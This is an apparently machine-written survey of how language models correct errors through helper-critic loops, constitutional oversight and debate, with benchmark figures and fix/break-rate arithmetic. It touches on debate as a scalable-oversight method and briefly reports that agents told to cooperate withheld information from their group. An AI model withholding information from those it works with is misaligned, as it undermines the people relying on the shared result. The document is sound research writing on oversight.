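# Debate, Constitutional Oversight and Helper-Critic Loops: How Language Models Correct Errors by Criticising Each Other

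## What adversarial critique is and how its effect is measured

Adversarial critique is a family of methods for catching a large language model's mistakes. One instance of a model (a single run with its own prompt and context) writes an answer, and another looks for faults in it. The first instance may then revise its answer, or a vote or a judge may decide which answer to accept. Both instances can be copies of the same model with different instructions.

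The main forms of adversarial critique are helper-critic loops, constitutional oversight and debate. A word problem in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows how they differ. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. One instance of ChatGPT treated the number of rubies as an unknown, subtracted 35 in the wrong place, tried a few values and arrived at 225.

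In a helper-critic loop, this instance would be the helper. A critic would read the problem and the answer and look for an error. It could object that 175 minus 35 makes 140 rubies, so the emeralds alone come to 280, more than the supposed total. The helper would then write a new answer, and the cycle would repeat until the critic had no objections or the loop reached its limit.

In constitutional oversight, the critic checks whether an answer violates any principle in a written list, called a constitution. Given a principle such as "use every quantity as the problem states it", the critic would catch the 225. Checking arithmetic is an unusual use of the method, though. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote the principles in *Constitutional AI* to discourage harmful, unethical or illegal advice.

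Debate brings in a second answer. In peer debate, model instances see each other's solutions and update their own. When Du and colleagues tried this with two instances, one changed its answer from 225 to 560 and, in the next round, to 595, which the other had given from the start. In judged debate, one side would argue for 225 and the other for 595, and a judge, either a person or a model, would read the exchange and pick a winner.

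### The four steps

These procedures draw on the same four steps: draft, criticise, revise and decide. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes self-correction as an initial response, feedback and refinement, which correspond to the first three. Deciding is a separate step here because the procedures differ most in how they do it.

| Pattern | Draft | Criticise | Revise | Decide |
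|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper-critic loop | Helper answers | Critic looks for errors | Helper rewrites | A stopping rule ends the loop |
| Constitutional oversight | Model answers | Model checks the answer against a principle | Model rewrites | The last revision stands, or a model picks the better of two answers |
| Peer debate | Each instance answers alone | Each reads the others' answers | Each updates its own answer | Usually a majority vote |
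| Judged debate | Two sides state answers | The sides argue in turn | None | Judge picks a winner |

Peer debate combines criticism and revision in one prompt, and an instance can update its answer without writing down an objection. Judged debate has no revision. In its original design, a side that switches arguments loses. In every case, ordinary computer code builds the prompts, calls the model and processes the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness.

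### Origins

The patterns appeared between 2018 and 2023. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed judged debate as a way to train systems whose work is too complicated for people to judge directly. In June 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Six months later, Bai and colleagues trained an assistant to be harmless using model critiques and about ten principles instead of human labels for harm. Du and colleagues introduced their version of peer debate in 2023 to improve answers, whereas the earlier work mainly aimed to supervise models on tasks that people struggle to check.

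### Two meanings of "debate"

The word "debate" covers procedures with different purposes. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, separates debate for answer generation from debate for oversight. In debate for answer generation, models exchange responses and revise them freely to improve a joint output. Debate for oversight uses competing arguments to help a judge assess an answer that the judge may be unable to produce or verify alone. The two sides play a zero-sum game, so neither gains by conceding. Irving and colleagues base the design of oversight debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treat as an empirical question.

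Researchers also measure success differently in each case. For peer debate, they count how often the group's final answer is right. For judged debate, they count how often the judge's verdict is right, and compare that with the accuracy of a judge who hears no debate, or who hears one model argue unopposed for an answer. The second baseline is called consultancy.

The literature does not consistently distinguish debate from oversight. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of debate. Across the 151 systems in those studies, the group made the final decision in 52.3% and a designated judge did in 39.1%. Having a judge does not make a system oversight, since some of these judges only merge the arguments into a final answer. The review excludes reflection by a single model and one-directional feedback,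 so a loop in which the critic never receives a reply would not count as debate.

### Sampling, voting and reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In a process called sampling, the program draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. The temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The output hardly varies when the temperature is near zero, but at higher temperatures copies of one model can give different answers to the same question. Models often also write out intermediate steps before the final answer, a practice called chain-of-thought, which gives a critic more to examine than the answer alone.

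Majority voting, or self-consistency, also relies on sampling but is much simpler than critique. It draws several answers to the same question and returns the most frequent one, with no exchange between the instances. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each independent draw is right with probability 0.6. A vote of three is then right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, and a vote of nine with probability 0.73. If each draw is right with probability 0.4, the probability for a vote of nine falls to 0.27. Voting therefore makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be returned, whether or not it is right. Critique could in principle do more, because a good objection can lead the instances to an answer that few draws contain. Du and colleagues report cases in which every instance began with a wrong answer and the group still ended on the right one.

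Critique can also be used in training. In reinforcement learning, each answer the model produces receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. When another model's judgement supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) distinguish criticism at answering time, which improves one episode without changing the model, from criticism in training, which alters all the model's later behaviour.

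### Why checking can be easier than producing

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) raised an obvious objection to having a model criticise its own work. They asked why a model that can correct an answer does not give the correct one in the first place.

The usual reply is that producing an answer takes a search and checking it does not. Saunders and colleagues illustrate this with 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause of a formula holds. Their example has nine variables, so there are 512 possible assignments. A solver may have to try many of them, while a critic only needs to find one clause that the proposed assignment fails. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds that any checker can be turned into a solver by testing one candidate after another, so the gap between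 the two tasks is the computation the search requires.

Factual questions involve a different asymmetry. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares it to the difference in human memory between recalling a name and picking it out of a list. Neither kind of advantage is guaranteed. Tayal and colleagues note that a model's own feedback cannot supply knowledge the model lacks, and for an essay or a story the check is only approximate.

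There is some direct evidence that models check work better than they produce it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the individual steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Each model agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than it had got right. This is a fairly low bar, since a checker that approved every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the share that was correct. The models did better than that, but the comparison doesn't show how many of the errors they caught.

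### What a fair test needs

A system built on critique calls the model many times, and extra calls tend to raise accuracy even without critique. The baseline should therefore use as much compute as the system being tested. Saunders and colleagues warned in 2022 that refinement through critiques might not be competitive given equal compute.

Peer debate is the standard example. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Du and colleagues reported 77% accuracy for one answer, 81% for a vote and 85% for debate. Their vote used three answers, but three instances that answer once and then debate for two rounds produce nine. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test problems and gave the vote nine answers as well. Debate scored 83.0%, which was 6.3 points higher than one answer (76.7%) but 5.2 points lower than the vote (88.2%).

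Newer models show a milder form of the same pattern. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models, comparing three instances debating over three rounds with a vote among nine answers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Question set | One answer | Peer debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
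| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Even with an equal number of calls, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote in this experiment, mostly because each instance had to reread the others' answers. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) allows the vote more than nine samples for this reason, and one debate variant still beats every vote on every benchmark tested. In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), which matches the number of calls, another variant stays ahead on average.

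Faulty set-ups can also make debate look worse than it is. Ferreira and colleagues found that long transcripts had overflowed the models' context windows, leaving empty final answers that the scoring program marked wrong. Debate first appeared to trail a vote with the same spread of temperatures by 1.84 points. When they reran the affected cases with more room, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

Even a matched vote does not isolate the effect of the other instances, because a debater also gets the chance to reconsider. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, therefore add a control in which each instance goes through the same number of rounds but never sees its peers' answers. Reconsidering alone can improve accuracy substantially. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 25.6% on a hard set of mathematics problems when it answered once, 58.8%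 after debate, and 61.0% when instances corrected themselves in isolation.

The first answer must also be a serious attempt. Huang and colleagues re-examined a writing task on which self-criticism had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When they put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-criticism lowered the score to 75.1. Kamoi and colleagues therefore ask that self-correction experiments start from the best initial responses the system can produce.

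Some early experiments used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so the loop never revised a correct answer and could not make it wrong. With the key, Huang and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 75.8% to 89.7%; without it, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round. Models have improved since, and *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports consistent gains from repeated refinement in reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The CommonsenseQA result still shows why a study should count the wrong answers that revision corrects separately from the correct answers it makes wrong.

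Two rates capture this. The fix rate *f* is the share of wrong answers that a round of critique makes right, and the break rate *b* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If accuracy before the round is *a*, accuracy afterwards is

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Critique raises a model's accuracy *a* only if (1 − *a*)*f* is larger than *ab*, where *f* is the share of wrong answers it fixes and *b* is the share of right answers it spoils. For a model that is right 90% of the time, *f* must be more than nine times *b*. A critic that fixes 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 4% of the right ones would lower this model's accuracy from 90% to 89.4%.

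Published counts need careful comparison because they use different denominators. Ferreira and colleagues report helpful changes in 7.6% of all instance-problem pairs and harmful changes in 4.0%. These figures give the net effect, but not how often wrong answers are corrected or correct ones overturned. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) compares those two rates. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it found that standard debate was more likely to overturn a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. Whether this lowers accuracy depends on how many answers were correct initially. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates changes caused by a model's peers from those that occur when the model just answers again.

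Users may take agreement among the instances as a sign that the answer is right, so evaluations should also count unanimous wrong answers. Batra and colleagues found that debate beat a vote using the same amount of compute by about one percentage point in two of three models, with an inconclusive gain in the third. In all three, debate produced unanimous wrong answers more often than having the instances reconsider alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

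## How critique differs from dividing a task among cooperating agents

Many systems divide a large task among several instances of a language model without asking any of them to criticise another. Developers usually call these instances agents because each can plan, use tools such as a search engine, and act on the results over many steps.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that researches a company merger. A planning agent, called the orchestrator, splits the question into parts. One worker looks at news and regulation, another reads the company's filings with the US securities regulator, and a third assesses the effect on operations. The orchestrator merges their findings into one answer. It can also ask them for more research, for up to five rounds in these experiments.

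Workers don't need to read each other's sources. If the worker assigned to filings copies a figure from the wrong year, the other workers have no reason to notice, and the orchestrator may see only the finished report.

In a critique system, one instance would research the whole question and write a complete answer. A critic would then receive the question, the answer and ideally the sources, with instructions to look for errors. It could catch a wrong figure by looking it up again. But it would not pursue new lines of research, so the system still could not handle a question too large for one instance.

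| | Dividing the task | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| What each agent sees | Its own part, plus whatever the orchestrator passes on | The same question and a complete answer to it |
| Instruction or reward | Finish the part | Find errors, or win the argument for one side |
| Meaning of disagreement | Two parts do not fit together | One of the answers may be wrong |
| How the results combine | The orchestrator merges the parts | The helper revises, or a vote or a judge decides |
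| What the extra cost buys | Wider coverage, often in less time | Another look at the same work |
| How errors spread | A mistake in one part enters the merged answer unchecked | A persuasive but wrong objection replaces a correct answer |

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an example of each kind of error from an experiment in which agents estimated probabilities. In a pipeline, where each agent hands its output to the next, the later agents settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In a group whose members criticised each other, a correct minority view disappeared under pressure to agree.

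Agents do not always cooperate when told to. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, eight models were told to maximise their group's revenue, but several withheld information from the others even though they gained nothing by it. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

### Division and debate on equal budgets

Kim and colleagues compared five ways of arranging agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks that require tools and many steps. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same tools and budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt.

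| Arrangement | How it works | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work alone; an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peer debate | Agents exchange arguments and seek a consensus | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator divides the work and checks the results | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
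| Hybrid | Centralised, with messages between workers | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

On average, debate and centralised division did about as well as a single agent, but the differences between task sets were much larger. On financial questions, the single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time, the centralised team 63.1% and the debaters 60.9%, so the debaters got most of the gain without an orchestrator. When agents have search tools, several working on the same question can find different documents, so a debate can widen the research as well as check it.

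The opposite happened on Plancraft, where agents craft objects in the game Minecraft. A single agent scored 56.8%, compared with 28.2% for a centralised team and 33.2% for debate. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material into place and crafted the wall. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. Because the token budget was fixed, the messages between agents left fewer tokens for the task.

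The error amplification factor of 17.2 for independent agents is an estimate, based on the tokens in their transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not mean that these agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also compare the share of tasks that each arrangement failed with the share that the single agent failed, and put this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table give 1.18 for independent agents, 1.01 for the centralised team and 0.98 for debate. In their statistical model, error amplification did not predict success on its own once they accounted for the other measures of coordination. It predicted success only in combination with the single agent's success rate, and did more harm where that rate was high.

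The aggregator in this experiment did not use voting, so any wrong output went into the final answer along with the right ones. The figure for independent agents is therefore not evidence against majority voting either.

The rate of logical contradictions was 16.8% with independent agents, 11.5% with debate and 9.1% with the centralised team. For omissions of earlier information, the rates were 24.1%, 11.2% and 8.3%. Checking seems to help whether a peer or an orchestrator does it. But more communication also created new errors. The rate of misunderstandings and conflicts between agents was 3.2% in debate and 12.4% in the hybrid arrangement. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the centralised team's lower error rate comes from dividing the work, because its orchestrator both assigns the parts and checks them.

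The best-supported finding is that once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks, adding others usually brought no improvement. The 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes this threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of test cases drawn from two sets of software and command-line tasks. Each case used only 20 tasks, so individual results are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Three newer models fit the pattern on a web research benchmark. With the best team, GPT-5.2 rose only from 45% to 48%, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50%.

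Dividing a task can also worsen results when the parts depend on each other. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents sharing a workload performed much worse than one agent doing all the work alone.

### Missing and superficial checks

A cooperative team can include an agent that verifies the result. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied how such teams go wrong. They collected more than 1,600 transcripts from seven systems working on coding, mathematics and general tasks. With help from human experts, they closely analysed 150 of the transcripts and identified 14 kinds of failure. They then used a language model to label the full collection.

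Problems with verification made up 23.5% of the failures. In 6.2% of failures the agents stopped too early, in 8.2% they checked the result incompletely or not at all, and in 9.1% they checked it and reached the wrong verdict. The remaining failures came from the system's design or from poor coordination between agents. A critic that reads only the final answer might catch some of the resulting errors, but it would not repair a badly specified role or recover information that one agent never passed on.

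Many verifiers checked only superficially, so having one was often not enough. ChatDev, which writes software with a team of agents, improved its success by 15.6% when Cemri and colleagues added a check against the task's objective. What a verifier checks may therefore matter more than whether the team has one.

The problem persists with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list of failures to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With Kimi K2, the figures were 83% and 43%. Some of this gap follows from the definition, since an agent can only approve a wrong result if there is one. We also can't tell from these figures how many of the failed runs would have succeeded with better checks.

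### Competitive and collaborative debate

A verifier in a cooperative team is a critic, so the two designs overlap. Debate can also be more or less cooperative, depending on the debaters' goals. *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of debate for deciding whether another model's response contained an error. The responses came from GPT-4 on three tasks: writing a math problem to given requirements, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question had an answer.

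In competitive debate, each side defends an assigned verdict before a judge. Consensus-seeking debate follows the peer debate of Du and colleagues. The new version, collaborative debate, still assigns the debaters opposite verdicts, but its prompt instructs them to look for decisive errors on both sides and accept the other side's valid points. They must also quote the text, state their confidence and name a possible weakness in their own argument.

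The researchers scored each method from 0 to 100 with F2. This measure combines precision (the share of flagged responses that contain an error) with recall (the share of faulty responses that the method flags) and gives recall more weight. The table shows averages over ten runs. The first model in each pair also acted as the judge.

| Debaters | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative | Better model alone |
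|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 | 77.3 |

Competitive debate scored far below a single model in every pair. Collaborative debate beat the better model by 2.6 and 2.1 points when the debaters were similarly strong. Collaborative debate with the weaker Mistral Small as a partner beat Llama but fell short of GPT-4o mini.

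F2 makes these differences look more meaningful than they are. About 62% of the responses contained an error, so a program that flagged every response would score about 89, higher than any method in the table. The published scores for GPT-4o mini and Llama in a separate single run are enough to calculate how many responses each method flagged. On both tasks below, 87 of the 140 responses were faulty and 53 were sound.

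| Method | Math problems: faulty flagged | Math problems: sound flagged | Answerability: faulty flagged | Answerability: sound flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 85 | 44 | 68 | 39 |
| Competitive debate | 56 | 28 | 32 | 12 |
| Collaborative debate | 87 | 48 | 78 | 42 |

On the math problems, collaborative debate caught every error, but it also flagged 48 of the 53 sound responses. On answerability, it flagged 90% of the faulty responses and 79% of the sound ones, a difference of about 10 percentage points. Competitive debate flagged 37% and 23%, a difference of 14 points. Collaborative debate was therefore no better at telling faulty responses from sound ones, and mostly made the judge more likely to report an error. It did produce more correct verdicts on answerability than competitive debate, 89 against 73, but flagging every response would have produced 87. A supervisor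 who worries more about missed errors than false alarms might still reasonably prefer collaborative debate.

The transcripts do support the complaint that competition encourages bad arguments. Chen and colleagues found debaters misreading the requirements, overstating their confidence and dwelling on side issues. When the two models' first answers differed, competitive debates also had the largest share of claims that an independent rater judged to contradict the material.

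Chen and colleagues explain this with a game-theory argument. If each debater can make an equally convincing case whether its verdict is right or wrong, even an ideal judge learns nothing about the truth from the transcript and can do no better than rely on the debaters' first answers. This assumption contradicts the premise of Irving and colleagues' judged debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The argument also doesn't explain why competitive debate did worse than a single model, because an ideal judge could ignore the transcript without losing accuracy. The judges in the experiment were evidently swayed by weak arguments.

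### Opposition or a second look

Competitive and collaborative debate both assign the debaters opposite verdicts, so comparing them mainly tests the effect of trying to win rather than opposition itself. The prompts also differ in other ways, including tone, but the extra requirements in the collaborative prompt seem to matter little. When Chen and colleagues removed the quotations, confidence estimates and self-criticism, the average F2 score fell only from 86.2 to 85.6.

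Voting and consensus-seeking debate are better comparisons for judging what opposition adds. In the single run with GPT-4o mini and Llama, a vote between the two models' independent verdicts scored 81.5, slightly less than GPT-4o mini alone (82.2). The score rose to 85.0 when the models discussed the response and sought agreement, and to 86.3 in collaborative debate with assigned sides. Over ten runs, collaborative debate scored between 0.6 and 2.6 points higher than consensus-seeking debate. Most of the improvement in this experiment therefore came from the exchange, and assigned opposition added little. These are F2 scores, so some of the improvement may again come from the models flagging errors more readily.

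A second check also helps more when it comes from a different model, because two copies of the same model tend to miss the same errors. With two copies of GPT-4o mini, collaborative debate scored 80.9 and competitive debate 61.2, both below the 82.2 that the model scored alone. A direct comparison is still needed to show whether a separate critic running the same model can beat a model that checks its own answer.

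Disagreement is most useful when the system examines it before resolving it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which classifies the ways agents' discussions fail, recommends preserving disagreements and checking the evidence behind them. In Chen and colleagues' collaborative version, the two debaters argue only if their first verdicts differ. This saves calls to the model, but if both make the same mistake, neither challenges it.

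## When a helper-critic loop fixes more answers than it breaks

In a helper-critic loop, the critic reviews every answer, including the correct ones. Whether the loop fixes more answers than it breaks depends on the information the critic receives, the criticism it writes and how readily the helper changes its answer when criticised.

### Steps of the loop

Parmar, Mehta and colleagues ran a helper-critic loop at Meta to clean data tables, described in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026). The helper receives a messy table and a goal, such as putting all phone numbers into one format, and proposes a list of operations. The critic compares each operation with the table and tells the helper whether to keep, drop or change it. The helper then writes a new list, and the cycle runs for up to three rounds. The researchers call this debate, although only the helper proposes an answer.

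The critic needs the same evidence as the helper. When Parmar and colleagues gave the helper and critic different halves of the table, the critic rejected correct operations because its rows had different problems. The score fell by 6.0 points, although a drop of that size could be due to chance.

A critic can tell the helper that its answer is wrong, where the error is, or how to correct it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats these as separate abilities. Knowing only that an answer is wrong can help. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models were told which of their multiple-choice answers were wrong, but not which option was right. Their accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than when they reflected without this information. Some of that gain doesn't require the model to understand its error, because a model that rules out one of four options and guesses among the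 rest will be right a third of the time.

The verdicts in that experiment came from the answer key. A real critic may be mistaken, so its objection should also include evidence that the helper can check, such as a cell in the table or a failed test.

The helper, or the code around it, then decides whether to act on the objection. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) studied 29 open-weight models that reviewed their own answers. For one model, OLMo-3-7B, the code kept the first answer unless the model's output included an explicit request for a change. There was no such request on 1,301 of 1,319 school math problems, and the loop neither fixed nor broke any answers.

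The loop needs a limit on the number of rounds, because a critic told to find errors may keep finding them. The most aggressive critic at Meta raised 23.5 issues per task, while one with a checklist raised 3.0. Later rounds tend to add little. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tested up to five passes and found almost no new information after the first revision, and *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* also reports diminishing returns from longer chains.

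### The arithmetic of repeated revision

With fix rate *f* and break rate *b*, one round takes a helper's accuracy from *a* to *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Suppose the loop fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones. If the helper starts with 70% of its answers right, it gains 6 percentage points from fixes and loses 3.5 from breaks, so its accuracy rises to 72.5%. If it starts at 90%, it gains 2 points and loses 4.5, so its accuracy falls to 87.5%.

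If the rates stay the same in later rounds, accuracy stops changing once fixes and breaks cancel out. This happens when *ab* = (1 − *a*)*f*, which gives a long-run level of

*f* / (*f* + *b*).

In the example, accuracy approaches 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%, whatever the helper's starting accuracy. Each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap (*f* + *b* = 0.25), so after five rounds the two helpers would be at 77.6% and 82.4%.

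Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived an equivalent formula and tested it with eight models. They measured both rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions followed the measured curves closely, and changing the starting accuracy did not change the accuracy the models approached. Their loop showed the model its previous answer and asked the question again, so the formula describes repeated revision in general and doesn't require a critic.

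Zhang's counts show how much the rates vary. The table covers one round of self-review on three sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (inferring causes from correlations). The last column gives *f* / (*f* + *b*), calculated from these counts. A model whose starting accuracy is above this value becomes less accurate.

| Model and questions | First accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate | Change in points | Break-even accuracy |
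|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 | 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 | 89% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 | 87% |

The two Llama models had the same fix rate. The smaller one broke right answers more than three times as often but gained 25.5 points, because it had few right answers to lose. Its starting accuracy of 17.4% is unusually low for this model on GSM8K, so a poor first attempt probably explains much of the gain.

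Across all the models Zhang tested, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Zhang also tried five wordings of the revision request with 11 models on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, while pressing the model to change its answer increased the number of correct answers it broke more than the number of wrong answers it fixed.

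A system can also choose which answers to revise. Zhang trained a classifier, or gate, to choose them using features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. Revising everything lowered Qwen2.5-7B from 80.8% to 72.3% on BoolQ, but the gate raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, a gate left Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1%, whereas revising everything would have brought it to 83.7%. Zhang considers the gate results exploratory, because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that the test questions were separate from the training data.

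### Where constant rates fail

The long-run formula assumes that the helper fixes the same share of its wrong answers in every round. In practice, it fixes the easy errors first, so the share falls. Suppose 30 answers are wrong. Ten contain slips that the helper fixes 60% of the time, and 20 rest on misunderstandings that it never fixes. The first round fixes six answers, a rate of 20%. If nothing else changes, the second round starts with four slips among 24 wrong answers, and the fix rate falls to 10%.

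The example of the two helpers at 70% and 90% also assumes that both fix and break answers at the same rates. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper attributes this to stronger models making fewer shallow mistakes, so the errors that remain are harder to correct. If so, the helper at 90% would probably lose more than the 2.5 points in the example.

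The mix of tasks also affects how well the rates of fixing and breaking answers predict accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) measured these rates on arithmetic problems of varying depth and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. The average error was 0.8 percentage points when the mix of depths stayed the same, but 7.1 points when the new problems were all of a single depth.

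Extra material in the prompt can also change the rates. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material written by a Mistral model, it broke 100. The experiment used only working programs, so it doesn't show whether the material would help repair faulty ones.

### Checking one's own work

The best-known early evidence against self-critique comes from Huang and colleagues in 2023. GPT-4 first answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly, but only 183 after reviewing its work once. From these totals, Reitich works out that GPT-4 must have broken between 8 and 17 right answers, a break rate of 4% to 9%. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key so that GPT-4 revised only its wrong answers, it fixed four of the nine and broke nothing, so it could correct some of its mistakes once they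 had been identified.

Tsui (2025) later tested whether models overlook errors because the text is their own. *Self-Correction Bench* placed the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. A model would correct the statement that 1 + 1 = 3 in the user's message, but when the statement was in its own reply, it would often end the reply without correcting it. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own text. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot.

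The blind spot is partly habit, since adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that rarely shows a writer correcting a mistake. Models trained on long chains of reasoning showed little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% figure should not be applied to current reasoning models.

Tsui's result also overstates how much a separate critic would help, because Tsui planted the errors and didn't ask the models to check their replies, as a loop would. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, which is still better than catching none.

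A more practical test is to have the same model review its work in a new session, without the conversation that produced the work. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. The table shows the results for three kinds of review. F1 combines precision and recall with equal weight.

| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Planted errors found | F1 |
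|---|---|---|
| One review in the original session | 28.3% | 27.1 |
| A second review in the original session | 22.7% | 21.7 |
| One review in a fresh session | 27.1% | 28.6 |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the old session, but it did not clearly beat a single review there. Song first reported an advantage over the single review too, but it disappeared after Song excluded one run whose records might not have been genuine model output. A fresh session takes little effort and may still be worthwhile, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it to find more errors than a single review in the old session. More than two thirds of the fresh session's objections matched none of the planted errors, and a helper that accepted them all could have damaged sound work.

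Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), gave the same 30 pieces to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together, one review by Claude in a fresh session and one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. The models found partly different errors. However, the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from adding a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

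### Criticism that the helper should have rejected

Parmar and colleagues at Meta show what happens when a helper trusts its critic too much. Their study covered more than 6,000 task-condition pairs, each one task run under one set-up. In the main comparison, the same model played both helper and critic. It either wrote a list of data-cleaning operations or searched a table for faulty cells. The score for the lists is the share of operations that refer to an existing column.

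| Model | Valid columns, helper alone | Valid columns, with critic | Error detection F1, helper alone | Error detection F1, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 87.1% | 85.5% | 19.1 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 66.7% | 7.8 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 91.2% | 78.5% | 15.0 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.0% | 64.5% | 14.5 | 21.9 |

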